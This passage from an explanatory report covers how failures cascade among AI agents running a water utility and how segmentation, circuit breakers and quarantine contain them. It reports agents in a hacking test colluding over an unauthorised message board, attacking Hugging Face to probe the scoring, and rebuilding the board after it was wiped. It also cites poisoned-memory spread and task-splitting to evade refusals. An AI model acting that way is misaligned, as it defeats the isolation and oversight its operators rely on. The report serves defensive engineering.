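| Simultaneous protective stops | Many devices stop at the same limit, which strains whatever is still running | Several pumping stations cut out on the same voltage dip, and the town's pressure falls |

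Even if the utility removed every network connection between its agents, they would still affect one another physically through the tank, which a firewall cannot prevent.

Sharing a model between agents produces common-cause failures, and using different models gives less protection than it might appear to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. These results come from test questions rather than operational decisions such as pumping orders, but they are a reason to doubt that a second model makes independent mistakes.

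Protective stops are difficult to deal with because every device may be working as designed. A pump that cuts out on low voltage protects its motor, and its designers had no reason to consider what happens when 20 pumps cut out in the same second.

### A false price at the water utility

At four on a winter afternoon, the pumps deliver 4 cubic metres a minute, which matches what the town draws, and the tank level is 3.6 m. The market data service then sends an electricity price for the next three hours that is ten times too high. The purchasing agent sells back half the power it had bought for that period and publishes a new plan. The pump-scheduling agent reads the plan and cuts the flow to 2 cubic metres a minute.

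The tank now loses 2 cubic metres a minute, so the level falls 2 cm a minute. After 80 minutes it reaches 2.0 m, the bottom of the pump-scheduling agent's envelope. Pressure drops by about 0.1 bar for each metre the level falls. Most residents notice nothing, but on the highest street, where pressure was already low, the upstairs taps slow to a trickle.

Meanwhile, the dosing agent reads the flow meter at the treatment works and treats the halved flow as halved demand. If the town really were using half as much water, the water would take 48 hours instead of 24 to reach the furthest tap. By the decay formula used for the baseline, the plant would then have to dose

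0.3 × e^(0.03 × 48) = 1.27 milligrams per litre

instead of 0.62. But the town is drawing as much as before, and half of it is coming out of the tank. The flow meter is accurate. It measures pumping, and the agent has mistaken that for consumption.

The gateway holds the request for an operator because 1.27 is far outside the usual range. The operator sees a genuine flow reading and a plausible reason. If she approves it and the pumps later refill the tank at 12 cubic metres a minute, the 20-minute refill puts 240 cubic metres of water with twice the necessary chlorine into the system. The water wouldn't poison anyone, but people would taste the chlorine, and the excess would form more by-products.

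After the false price, no equipment broke and every agent acted reasonably on the information it had. The mass balance stayed at zero because the falling water level exactly accounted for the missing inflow. Staff investigating the complaints about taste would have to trace the problem back through the chlorine request, the reduced flow and the purchasing plan to the price. If the pump-scheduling agent had also read the price feed directly, it might have reduced the flow anyway, and disconnecting it from the purchasing agent would not have helped.

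Power grids have a related problem even when prices are right. The trade outlet Enlit reports that the final investigation of the April 2025 Iberian blackout warned about rapid changes in the power that plants and consumers feed into the grid. It gave the example of solar plants quickly cutting output after prices turn negative, which can abruptly change flows on transmission lines.

### How large a cascade becomes

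The simplest mathematical description of a cascade is the branching model. Suppose each failure directly causes m others on average. One initial failure then causes m failures, these cause m², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

for m below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of things to break. The last column of the table also assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

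| m | Expected total, including the initial failure | Share of cascades that end with the initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |

Small reductions in m matter most when m is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total from 10 to 5, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 only reduces the total from 2 to 1.7.

The last column shows why a plant can be close to trouble without anyone noticing. Between m = 0.8 and m = 0.95, the expected total quadruples, but the share of failures that stay isolated barely changes. Cascade sizes also vary widely. At m = 0.9, the standard deviation is 30 failures, three times the average, because most cascades are small and a few are very large.

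That spread makes m hard to measure. Suppose an operator of many plants records 40 initial faults and 160 failures in all. The average is 4 failures per initial fault, so the estimate of m is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the next initial fault leads to 200 failures, which the operator had little reason to expect from the earlier records, the average rises to 8.8 and the estimate of m to 0.89.

The model also assumes that m stays constant and that failures occur independently. Neither assumption holds when the surviving equipment has to do the work of whatever has failed. Suppose five power lines share 400 megawatts equally, so that each carries 80, and each disconnects above 100. If lightning takes out one line, the other four carry 100 each and stay connected. If the lines share 405 megawatts, the other four must carry just over 101 each, and all disconnect. A branching model fitted to ordinary days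 would put m at zero, so it would not predict the loss of the remaining lines after a load increase of little more than 1 per cent.

When a line fails on a real grid, its load shifts to other lines according to their electrical properties rather than evenly, so the next line to fail may be far from the first. Failures can also spread among computers that share work. If one of five gateway servers fails, the other four receive its requests as well as their own.

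### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known theory of cascades between two systems. It was motivated by the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power stations and the communications network that controlled them depended on each other. In the model, every node in one network relies on one node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected part of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners. This breaks up the second network, which disables more nodes in the first, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

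A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected part until 75 per cent of its nodes are gone, and that part shrinks gradually. When two such networks depend on each other completely, removing about 39 per cent of the nodes in one destroys both, and the collapse is sudden. Networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wider spread in the number of links per node made interdependent pairs more vulnerable.

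Later work narrowed the result considerably. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. In *Percolation transitions are not always sharpened by making networks interdependent* (2011), Son, Grassberger and Paczuski found no sudden collapse when the nodes lay on a grid and each node depended on the one at the same location in the other network. Real pipes and power lines resemble such a grid more than a random network, because they mostly connect places that are close together.

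A more fundamental objection is that the model leaves out how electricity flows. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali et al., 2017) simulated power flow and let the communications network help operators respond to a developing cascade. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling between the two networks made the power grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simpler model predicts.

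The effect of connecting an AI agent to a plant depends on what happens when the connection fails. If the pumps stop whenever the agent is unavailable, they depend on it completely, as Buldyrev and colleagues assumed. If a fallback controller takes over, the plant runs somewhat less efficiently without the agent, and the connection may do more good than harm the rest of the time.

### The Iberian blackout

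The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the most serious of three large outages that year with detailed public explanations. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

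Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work but strongly affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power keeps the voltage down, and many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day. When a generator disconnected because of high voltage, it also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and other generators disconnected.

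The major losses began at 12:32:57, when the grid lost 355 megawatts in the province of Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 across five provinces. By 12:33:21, every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected. The decisive part of the cascade took 24 seconds, too short for anyone in a control room to intervene. Operators had to connect Spain's equipment for absorbing reactive power by hand, and only about 58 per cent of its capacity was in use at 12:32.

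Some earlier decisions had reduced the safety margin. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and generators disconnected at voltages not far above the Spanish limit. In the half-hour before the blackout, the operators twice damped power swings across the grid, using measures that raised the voltage. The voltage on the transmission grid was still below 435 kilovolts when early disconnections occurred (Bialek, 2026). For this reason, a news release quoted in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* describes some of the disconnections as apparently improper. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings didn't match the requirements or the needs of the grid.

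The blackout was therefore partly a cascade and partly a common-cause failure. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining generators, and large numbers of them disconnected almost together because protection settings were unsuitable at many sites.

The grid's last defence probably made matters worse. As generators tripped, the frequency fell, and automatic equipment disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the right response to a power shortage, but according to Bialek, those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators tripped. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says that the transmission grid's defence systems activated as planned but couldn't isolate an incident of this kind.

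ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid reductions in output among the causes, but not AI.

### The AWS outage

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with two programs that were each performing their normal task. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB, a database used by many other AWS services, has an automated system for managing its addresses. One program writes lists of the database's current addresses. Three independent copies of a second program, called Enactors, publish the lists, so that publishing can continue if one copy fails.

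That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the published one, but by the time it reached the database's main address, a second Enactor had published a much newer list there. The slow Enactor overwrote that list with its older one. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up and deleted the older list as out of date, although it was now live. This left the main address empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

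Customers could reach the database again in less than three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost regular contact with many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to re-establish contact with all of them. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

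The backlog then reached the system that sends network settings to new servers. Some servers went into use before their settings arrived and failed their health checks, although the equipment was sound. Automatic protection then removed working capacity, sometimes leaving too little to carry the load, until engineers switched the protection off at 9.36 am.

A smaller failure in the same outage locked legitimate customers out of AWS's support site. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-data service if that service failed to respond, but the service responded with invalid data. Similarly, a crashed agent is easier for other agents to handle than one that sends a wrong number in the correct format.

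AWS describes conventional automation and doesn't mention AI, but the problem would be familiar to anyone who runs several agents. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Similarly, a pumping order can be safe when an agent proposes it and unsafe ten minutes later.

### The stalled robotaxis

The third case directly involved AI. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

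The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it handled more than 7,000 of them that day, but occasionally a car sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. In a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some of the responses.

A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If a power cut raises that to 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 15 minutes to answer. Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS notes that this happened with some robotaxis, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each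 car as independent.

The power cut was a common cause because it left the whole fleet facing dark traffic signals. The team that answered the requests was a shared resource, and the blocked streets were a shared physical process. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. The company also announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

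Waymo says the AI's driving decisions were mostly sound. The bottleneck was a safeguard that works well when only one car is unsure at a time. A utility that sends its agents' unusual commands to an operator for approval has the same weakness, because a storm or a burst main makes many commands unusual at once.

### Errors in teams of language models

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes cascading failures among its ten main risks for AI agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) defines a cascading failure as one fault or malicious event that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". According to SC Media, OWASP emphasises amplification, in which a small initial defect grows to affect the whole system. The false electricity price would fit this definition.

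Another OWASP document, a draft system for scoring agent risks, defines these failures as starting with a security compromise of one agent, which would exclude an accidental error or a broken sensor. Its list of risks is broader and includes agents that each follow safe instructions but together do damage, and false output that other agents accept as legitimate input. The broader version is more useful for a water plant, because a wrong number affects the water in the same way whether or not it came from an attacker.

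There is less evidence that cascading failures already happen than for other risks in OWASP's top ten. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos et al., 2025) presents the ten risks as a response to real incidents and names examples for six of them, but not for cascading failures. In its illustration of a cascade, an agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents act on the alert and shut systems down.

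Researchers have studied how failures spread between agents by planting errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) tested six systems of language-model agents on four kinds of task, making some agents unreliable by either rewriting their instructions or inserting mistakes into their messages. Teams in which one agent directed others who also talked to each other lost 5.5 per cent of their performance. Of the two other structures, a chain and a group of equals, one lost 10.5 per cent and the other 23.7 per cent. Letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an inspector to review messages corrected up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

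*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a similar advantage for central coordination. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so the larger figure reflects errors that reached the final answer unchecked, not how readily one agent misleads another.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how a deliberate attack spread among up to a million simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. They placed a specially altered image in one agent's memory. The image caused harmful behaviour and passed from agent to agent until it had infected the population. In their theory, the image dies out if agents lose it quickly enough relative to the rate at which they pass it on, a threshold much like m = 1 in the branching model.

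A reviewer between agents lowers m. If each error would otherwise cause 0.9 more, a reviewer that catches half of them lowers m to 0.45 and the expected total from 10 to 1.8. A reviewer may catch far fewer, though. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe a reviewing agent that accepts an invented software function because it trusts the agent that proposed it. They also note that security filters that rewrite messages can introduce new errors by removing context.

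None of these experiments involved a plant. The teams mostly worked on text, code and test problems, where a vague or false sentence can pass easily from one agent to the next. A gateway that accepts only a number within a fixed range blocks much of that, but it would still pass a wrong flow command within that range.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test of OpenAI agents' hacking abilities in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It concluded that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

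The 700 participants can't all be counted as failures in a cascade, since the total doesn't show how many joined because of another agent's message. OpenAI's agents had similar tasks and probably similar models, so some might have attempted the attack alone. Separating the effect of the messages from the effect of these similarities would require a comparison with agents that really were isolated. Exposure to the group also didn't determine what every agent did, since roughly 500 didn't join.

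The finding that applies most directly to a plant is that agents designed to be isolated were not isolated in operation. They found a channel that their developers hadn't intended, and many used it to work together. A utility that believes its three agents are separate should test whether they can communicate, including through shared folders, logs and databases where one agent can write something that another will read.

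The incident is much weaker evidence about physical damage. The agents were in a hacking test, they could run code, and they attacked computers. An agent that can send only a flow setpoint through a gateway has far fewer ways to recruit others or exploit their systems. The test also had no tank or power line to carry effects from one agent to another, and no physical process with its own delays and limits. METR's findings are evidence that agents can coordinate across a boundary their developers trusted, but they can't show how often a group of plant agents would do so or whether the plant's interlocks would work.

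A plant is in one respect harder to protect than OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI could in principle have removed every channel between its agents, but the utility's agents share the same water. If the pump-scheduling agent makes a mistake that changes the flow, the dosing agent can react to that change without receiving a message. Disconnecting the two agents would leave the dosing agent with less information about why the flow had changed.

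## How the spread of failures is contained

Cutting every link between the water utility's agents would stop wrong messages from spreading, but a failure could still spread through the tank. The utility therefore has to decide which links to keep, how much influence each should have, and how quickly to cut it when something goes wrong.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a formula that connects these decisions. In their model of a team of language-model agents, a false claim starts to spread if

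β · ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent relies on a false claim after reading it in one message, δ is the chance that it drops the claim in the next round, and ρ is the density of connections, which equals 3 if every agent reads the output of three others. With β at 0.2 and δ at 0.5, a claim spreads when each agent reads three others (βρ = 0.6 > 0.5) and dies out when each reads two (βρ = 0.4 < 0.5).

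Removing connections lowers ρ, weakening them lowers β, and cutting off or correcting faulty agents faster raises δ. The formula doesn't cover a flawed update that reaches all the agents directly, because it doesn't need to spread from one agent to another.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to tests on four team structures and found δ between 0 and 0.025, which means the agents almost never dropped a false claim unaided. Correction therefore had to come from outside. The researchers treat the formula as a rough guide rather than a guarantee.

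### What one boundary can do

The branching model shows how much a boundary can help. Suppose a company runs hundreds of agents and each failure causes 1.2 others on average, so a cascade can keep growing. The company then puts a check on every link, and the checks stop half of the failures that try to pass. That takes m from 1.2 to 0.6, and the expected total, including the initial failure, to

1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

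This works only if every failure has to cross a checked link to spread. If half of the 1.2 further failures that each failure causes on average spread another way, such as through shared water, m falls only to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the expected total is 10 failures.

The calculation also assumes that the check has an independent one-half chance of stopping each failure. Suppose instead that it always stops the kinds of fault it can detect, which make up half of all faults, and never stops the rest. The undetected faults still spread with m at 1.2, and under the Poisson assumption about 31 per cent of them start a cascade that keeps growing. That is nearly one in six of all initial faults, compared with none if m is 0.6 for every fault.

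### Fewer connections

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows traffic between them only at controlled points. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends it to limit the damage from a failed agent, and recommends putting high-risk agents in separate domains and giving each agent unique keys. At the utility, the dosing and pump-scheduling agents would run in different zones, and neither could log in as the other.

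Zones that are drawn as separate on a diagram may still be connected on the network. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the default settings of a widely available program for running coding agents. The program put each agent in its own container, a packaged software environment that looks separate, but the containers shared a network. The researchers started a small service in one container and read its data from another. Switching off the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer.

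Agents that behave well alone may follow another agent's bad example. Wu and colleagues gave models 20 kinds of task and recorded harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal runs. When the models had to continue harmful work that another model had begun, the share rose to 40 to 95 per cent. The researchers inserted that work directly, so the result shows how susceptible the models were but not how often harmful behaviour would spread in practice.

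Narrower permissions limit what a compromised agent can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each sub-agent receives only part of its parent's permissions and remaining damage budget, its maximum damage can't exceed the parent's. The budget depends on scores that engineers assign to each resource. The proof covers only what an agent can reach with its own permissions. In the false-price example, the purchasing agent's plan halved the flow of the pumps, although the agent had no permission to run them.

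One-way data flow would have blocked that plan. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the agencies recommend sending data from OT networks to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access to OT. The purchasing agent could then read the tank level but couldn't send anything back. A person would have to enter its plan by hand, and might ask why it halved the pumping on an ordinary day. The utility would lose some of the savings it bought the agent for.

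If the utility can protect only a few connections well, it should start with whatever feeds all the others. In one of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, an error planted in the supervising agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7 per cent of it. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that teams with a director cope best with a faulty agent, because a supervisor can filter its workers' mistakes but has no other agent to filter its own. The utility's shared plant data store and command gateway are in the same position as the supervisor.

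### Weaker connections

When a link has to stay, operators can reduce its influence. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends checking that each message is recent and hasn't been altered. If every purchasing plan expired after ten minutes, an old one couldn't take effect late the way the outdated address list did in the AWS outage.

Neither check catches a genuine, recent message with a wrong number in it. To catch that error, the receiving side has to work out the consequences of the message. The false plan called for 2 cubic metres a minute over three hours, or 360 cubic metres, while the town would use 720. The other 360 would have to come from the tank, which has an area of 100 square metres, so the water level would fall by 3.6 m, leaving the tank empty.

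Rate limits protect shared resources. If the gateway can handle 60 requests a minute and each of the three agents is limited to 15, an agent stuck in a loop can't use up the capacity the other two need.

A limit on how fast one agent's message can change another's behaviour gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a plan may lower the pump flow by at most 0.5 cubic metres a minute every five minutes. The flow then takes 15 minutes to drop from 4 to 2, and the tank loses 15 cubic metres in that time instead of 30. But the tank level still reaches 2.0 m after 87½ minutes, instead of 80 without the limit. A delay helps only if a person or program uses the extra time to find the mistake.

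### The circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker contains the spread of failures automatically. It sits on one link and is in one of three states. The states are named after those of an electrical switch, so "closed" means that the link works.

- **Closed:** messages pass, and the breaker counts faults. After too many, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every message, and the receiver uses a default. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
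- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few messages through as a test. If they are good, it closes. If one is bad, it opens again.

For the link from the purchasing agent to the pump-scheduling agent, the utility might choose these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal traffic | One plan every 5 minutes |
| What counts as a fault | A plan that is over 2 minutes late, is unreadable, or would take the tank below 2.5 m within three hours |
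| Closed to open | 3 faults in a row |
| While open | The pump-scheduling agent ignores the plans and matches the town's demand |
| Open to half-open | After 30 minutes, or 60 after a failed test |
| Half-open to closed | 3 good plans in a row, which the breaker checks but the agent doesn't yet follow |

The pump-scheduling agent also discards each faulty plan as it arrives, so it doesn't act on the first two while the breaker is counting. The next table follows the false price from four o'clock, assuming the market data service corrects it at 17:30.

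| Time | Breaker | What happens | Tank level | Level without the breaker and its check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Closed | The plan to halve pumping fails the check, and the agent keeps the previous plan | 3.6 m | 3.6 m |
| 16:10 | Opens | The third faulty plan arrives, and an operator gets an alert | 3.6 m | 3.4 m |
| 16:40 | Half-open, then open | The test plan still relies on the false price | 3.6 m | 2.8 m |
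| 17:20 | Open | The pumps continue to match demand | 3.6 m | 2.0 m |
| 17:40 | Half-open | The first good plan arrives | 3.6 m | Refilling |
| 17:50 | Closes | The third good plan arrives | 3.6 m | Refilling |

The breaker protects the tank but not the budget, because the purchasing agent has already sold half of the evening's electricity. Protecting the budget requires a separate limit on trades.

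The definition of a fault matters more than the timing. A breaker that counted only missing messages as faults would have stayed closed, because every false plan arrived on time. One that rejected any unusually high price would open during a real shortage, when the utility most needs to save power. Checking the tank level avoids both problems if the demand forecast is sound.

Opening the breaker only after three failures in a row reduces false trips. If 1 per cent of good plans fail the check by chance, a breaker that opened at every failure would trip about three times a day, while one that waited for three in a row would trip about once in nine and a half years. The true rate would be higher, because a poor demand forecast could make a whole afternoon's plans fail together.

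If many links have breakers, the utility should add a random wait before each test. Otherwise the breakers all test at once and may overload a service that is just recovering, as happened to the server-management system at AWS.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) applies breaker states to a whole network of 17 agents. When one agent fails, the method blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the worked example, this blocks six agents and leaves ten running. The method needs only a map of dependencies, but it also blocks agents that never received a bad output.

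### Quarantine and what tests have found

By the time an alert sounds, other agents may already have read the bad output. Quarantine isolates those agents as well as the one that produced it, which requires a record of which agents read which outputs. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps such a record and compares ways of containing a fault after an alert. The table gives results from 42 runs of software workflows. A run counts as clean if no action based on the bad data reached a protected target after the alert.

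| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Stop all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine every agent the bad data reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block only the harmful actions the bad data could lead to | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Stopping only the faulty agent usually came too late. In the team's separate smart-home and workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert arrived. Agents that had read the bad data issued the other 75 later, so cancelling queued commands would have prevented almost none of the 76.

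Another option was to return the whole workflow to an earlier checkpoint and rerun it. This was clean in all 18 runs, but it repeated 25 external actions. Unlike repeating a calculation, repeating an order to add chlorine could do harm.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with physical equipment. Language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby by switching lamps and posting announcements, and the researchers corrupted a calendar entry. The agents carried out dozens of wrong actions without containment, but none after the alert when containment was on. A separate record showed that none of the 704 lamp commands the system held back had switched a lamp. Full quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule, while the narrower block let it answer five of six correctly.

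Lamps differ greatly from pumps, because a lamp stops when its command does and a wrong command harms nobody. The comparison in the table also started from a correct alert that the researchers supplied, so it didn't test the hard problem of detection. The system isn't designed for agents that try to evade it. Its central record is also a bottleneck, and in a stress test with 63 agents it fell as much as 91 seconds behind. Only 1 of the 22 runs was clean.

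Detecting an error without isolating it achieves very little. Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks the claims in agents' messages and blocks or returns false ones. They tested it on data-analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, with no physical equipment. Its three modes kept the error out of the final result in 89 to 94 per cent of runs. When they kept the checks but removed the blocking, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. Successful runs with the full filter took between 150 and 218 seconds on average, which is slow given that the utility's tank can overflow in 300 seconds.

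None of these tests involved an industrial plant. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) finds that research on isolating agents from each other is less systematic than research on attacks through users or the surrounding system.

Quarantine also has to include the places where agents leave messages. Zhan and colleagues report that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the storage that its agents had used as a message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built a new one.

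### Fewer shared causes

None of the measures described so far help if all three agents receive the same flawed model. The utility could use different models or vendors, but the earlier comparison of more than 350 models showed that they often make the same mistakes. Each additional model also needs its own baseline, tests and contract. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add that an attacker can divide a harmful task among different models so that no model receives enough of it to refuse.

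For the hazards that matter most, a simple device such as the tank's float switch is a better safeguard than a second vendor's model.

Releasing updates in stages costs less than buying different models. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 per cent of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

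How long a utility should wait before updating more agents depends on how often the updated agent acts. Suppose a new model version makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 1,000. The utility has to observe about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such mistake. That takes about two days for the pump-scheduling agent, which makes one decision a minute, and 125 days for the dosing agent, which makes one an hour. The utility could therefore try a new version on pump scheduling first, with the agent only making recommendations, and update the other agents afterwards.

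Staggering updates misses flaws that the first agent's task doesn't trigger. A version that misreads negative numbers might schedule pumps correctly for months, because flows in this system are never negative, and then fail on its first negative electricity price. Each agent therefore still needs tests on its own task. Urgent security fixes are an exception to staggering, because each day of delay leaves the remaining agents exposed.

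### What power grids do

Power grids have contained failures automatically for decades. When the frequency falls to preset levels, relays disconnect blocks of customers, a method called load shedding. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, relays disconnect the first blocks at about 49 hertz. Each relay measures the frequency locally and acts without an order from a control room.

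On 4 November 2006, a cascade of line failures that began in Germany split the continental grid into three parts. The western part had about 9,000 megawatts less supply than demand. Relays there disconnected around 17,000 megawatts of demand, and some 15 million households lost power, but the rest of western Europe kept power. Operators rejoined the three parts within 40 minutes.

Load shedding can also fail or make things worse. In the Iberian blackout, it corrected the frequency problem but worsened the voltage problem. In South Australia on 28 September 2016, storms disturbed the voltage, and nine wind farms cut their output because they shared a type of setting that limited how many disturbances they would ride through. The link to the neighbouring state overloaded and disconnected, and the frequency then fell too fast for load shedding to save the system.

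Deliberate islanding divides a failing grid into parts that can supply themselves. Mumbai has an automatic scheme that separates the city from the surrounding grid, and it had kept the city supplied through several failures before 12 October 2020. That day it didn't prevent a citywide blackout, because local power stations were producing much less than the city was using. In early 2020, a storm destroyed transmission towers and accidentally islanded South Australia again, but the state ran alone for more than two weeks. By then it had large batteries, and the grid operator required enough conventional generators to stay running.

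An agent's zone also needs its own source of essential inputs before anyone cuts it off. If the dosing controller gets its flow reading from another zone, it needs a local flow meter or a default setting that works without one. As in load shedding, the utility could also base its most urgent responses on something each device can measure by itself, such as a tank level, and give up the least important functions first. For example, it can go a day without cheap electricity, but chlorine dosing has to continue.

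A grid has two features that groups of agents lack. Every relay can measure how serious an imbalance is from the grid's frequency, whereas no single measurement shows how many agents have accepted a false price. Disconnecting a customer removes all of their demand, but isolating an agent that has read false data may leave that data in its memory. In one of the *Airlock* tests, a bad schedule was already in an assistant's memory when the alert came, and no form of containment made its answers correct again.

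### What isolation costs

A link that can spread trouble can also bring help. Suppose two towns each have a pumping station with a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, and a pipe lets either station supply both. Let p be that chance, and c the chance that one station's failure brings down the other, for example by overloading it. The probability that both towns lose their water is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)c

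With c at 0.1, each town has a 0.43 per cent chance of losing its water, compared with 2 per cent without the pipe, so the connection makes both towns safer. But the chance of both losing it at once rises more than tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.43 per cent, and when that happens neither town can send the other a tanker.

Setting the expression equal to p gives c = ½, whatever the value of p. The pipe reduces each town's risk if failures spread less than half the time. A valve that closes quickly when trouble starts lowers c and keeps the help available. For AI agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly recommends the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task.

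### Trading halts

Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, but traders can anticipate them, unlike the equipment that grid relays act on. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent halt operated on four days in March 2020. Each time, trading resumed and the index's fall did not reach 13 per cent, although nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

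China introduced a similar system on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Both limits were reached on the first day. On 7 January, the index fell 5 per cent, then reached the 7 per cent limit only a minute or two after the pause, closing the market after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the system that evening and said it had done more harm than good.

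Investors probably hurried to sell before the breaker closed the market, which economists call the magnet effect. The evidence is limited because it covers only two days, investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, and share prices fell further that month without the breaker. Even so, the thresholds for a pause and a full closure were only two percentage points apart, which gave investors a strong reason to hurry.

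*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar breakers for large groups of AI agents, ranging from limits on individual agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. The proposal is untested, and the Chinese case suggests that agents might act early to avoid a breaker. If the purchasing agent learned that the gateway blocks all trades after a certain price change, it might buy before the block, and other companies' agents might do the same. An agent that schedules pumps could similarly learn to move water before a valve closes. Widely spaced limits would give agents less reason to hurry.

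### Stopping three agents in order

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software company's executive, argues that a complete shutdown can do more damage than the incident. The false-price example shows how this could happen at the utility if all three agents were in alarm and were stopped at once.

Suppose it is five o'clock, the utility has no circuit breaker, and the false plan has cut the pumps to 2 cubic metres a minute. An operator has refused the dosing agent's request for more chlorine, so the setpoint is still 0.62 milligrams per litre. The dosing controller multiplies the setpoint by the flow and adds 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 grams of chlorine a minute.

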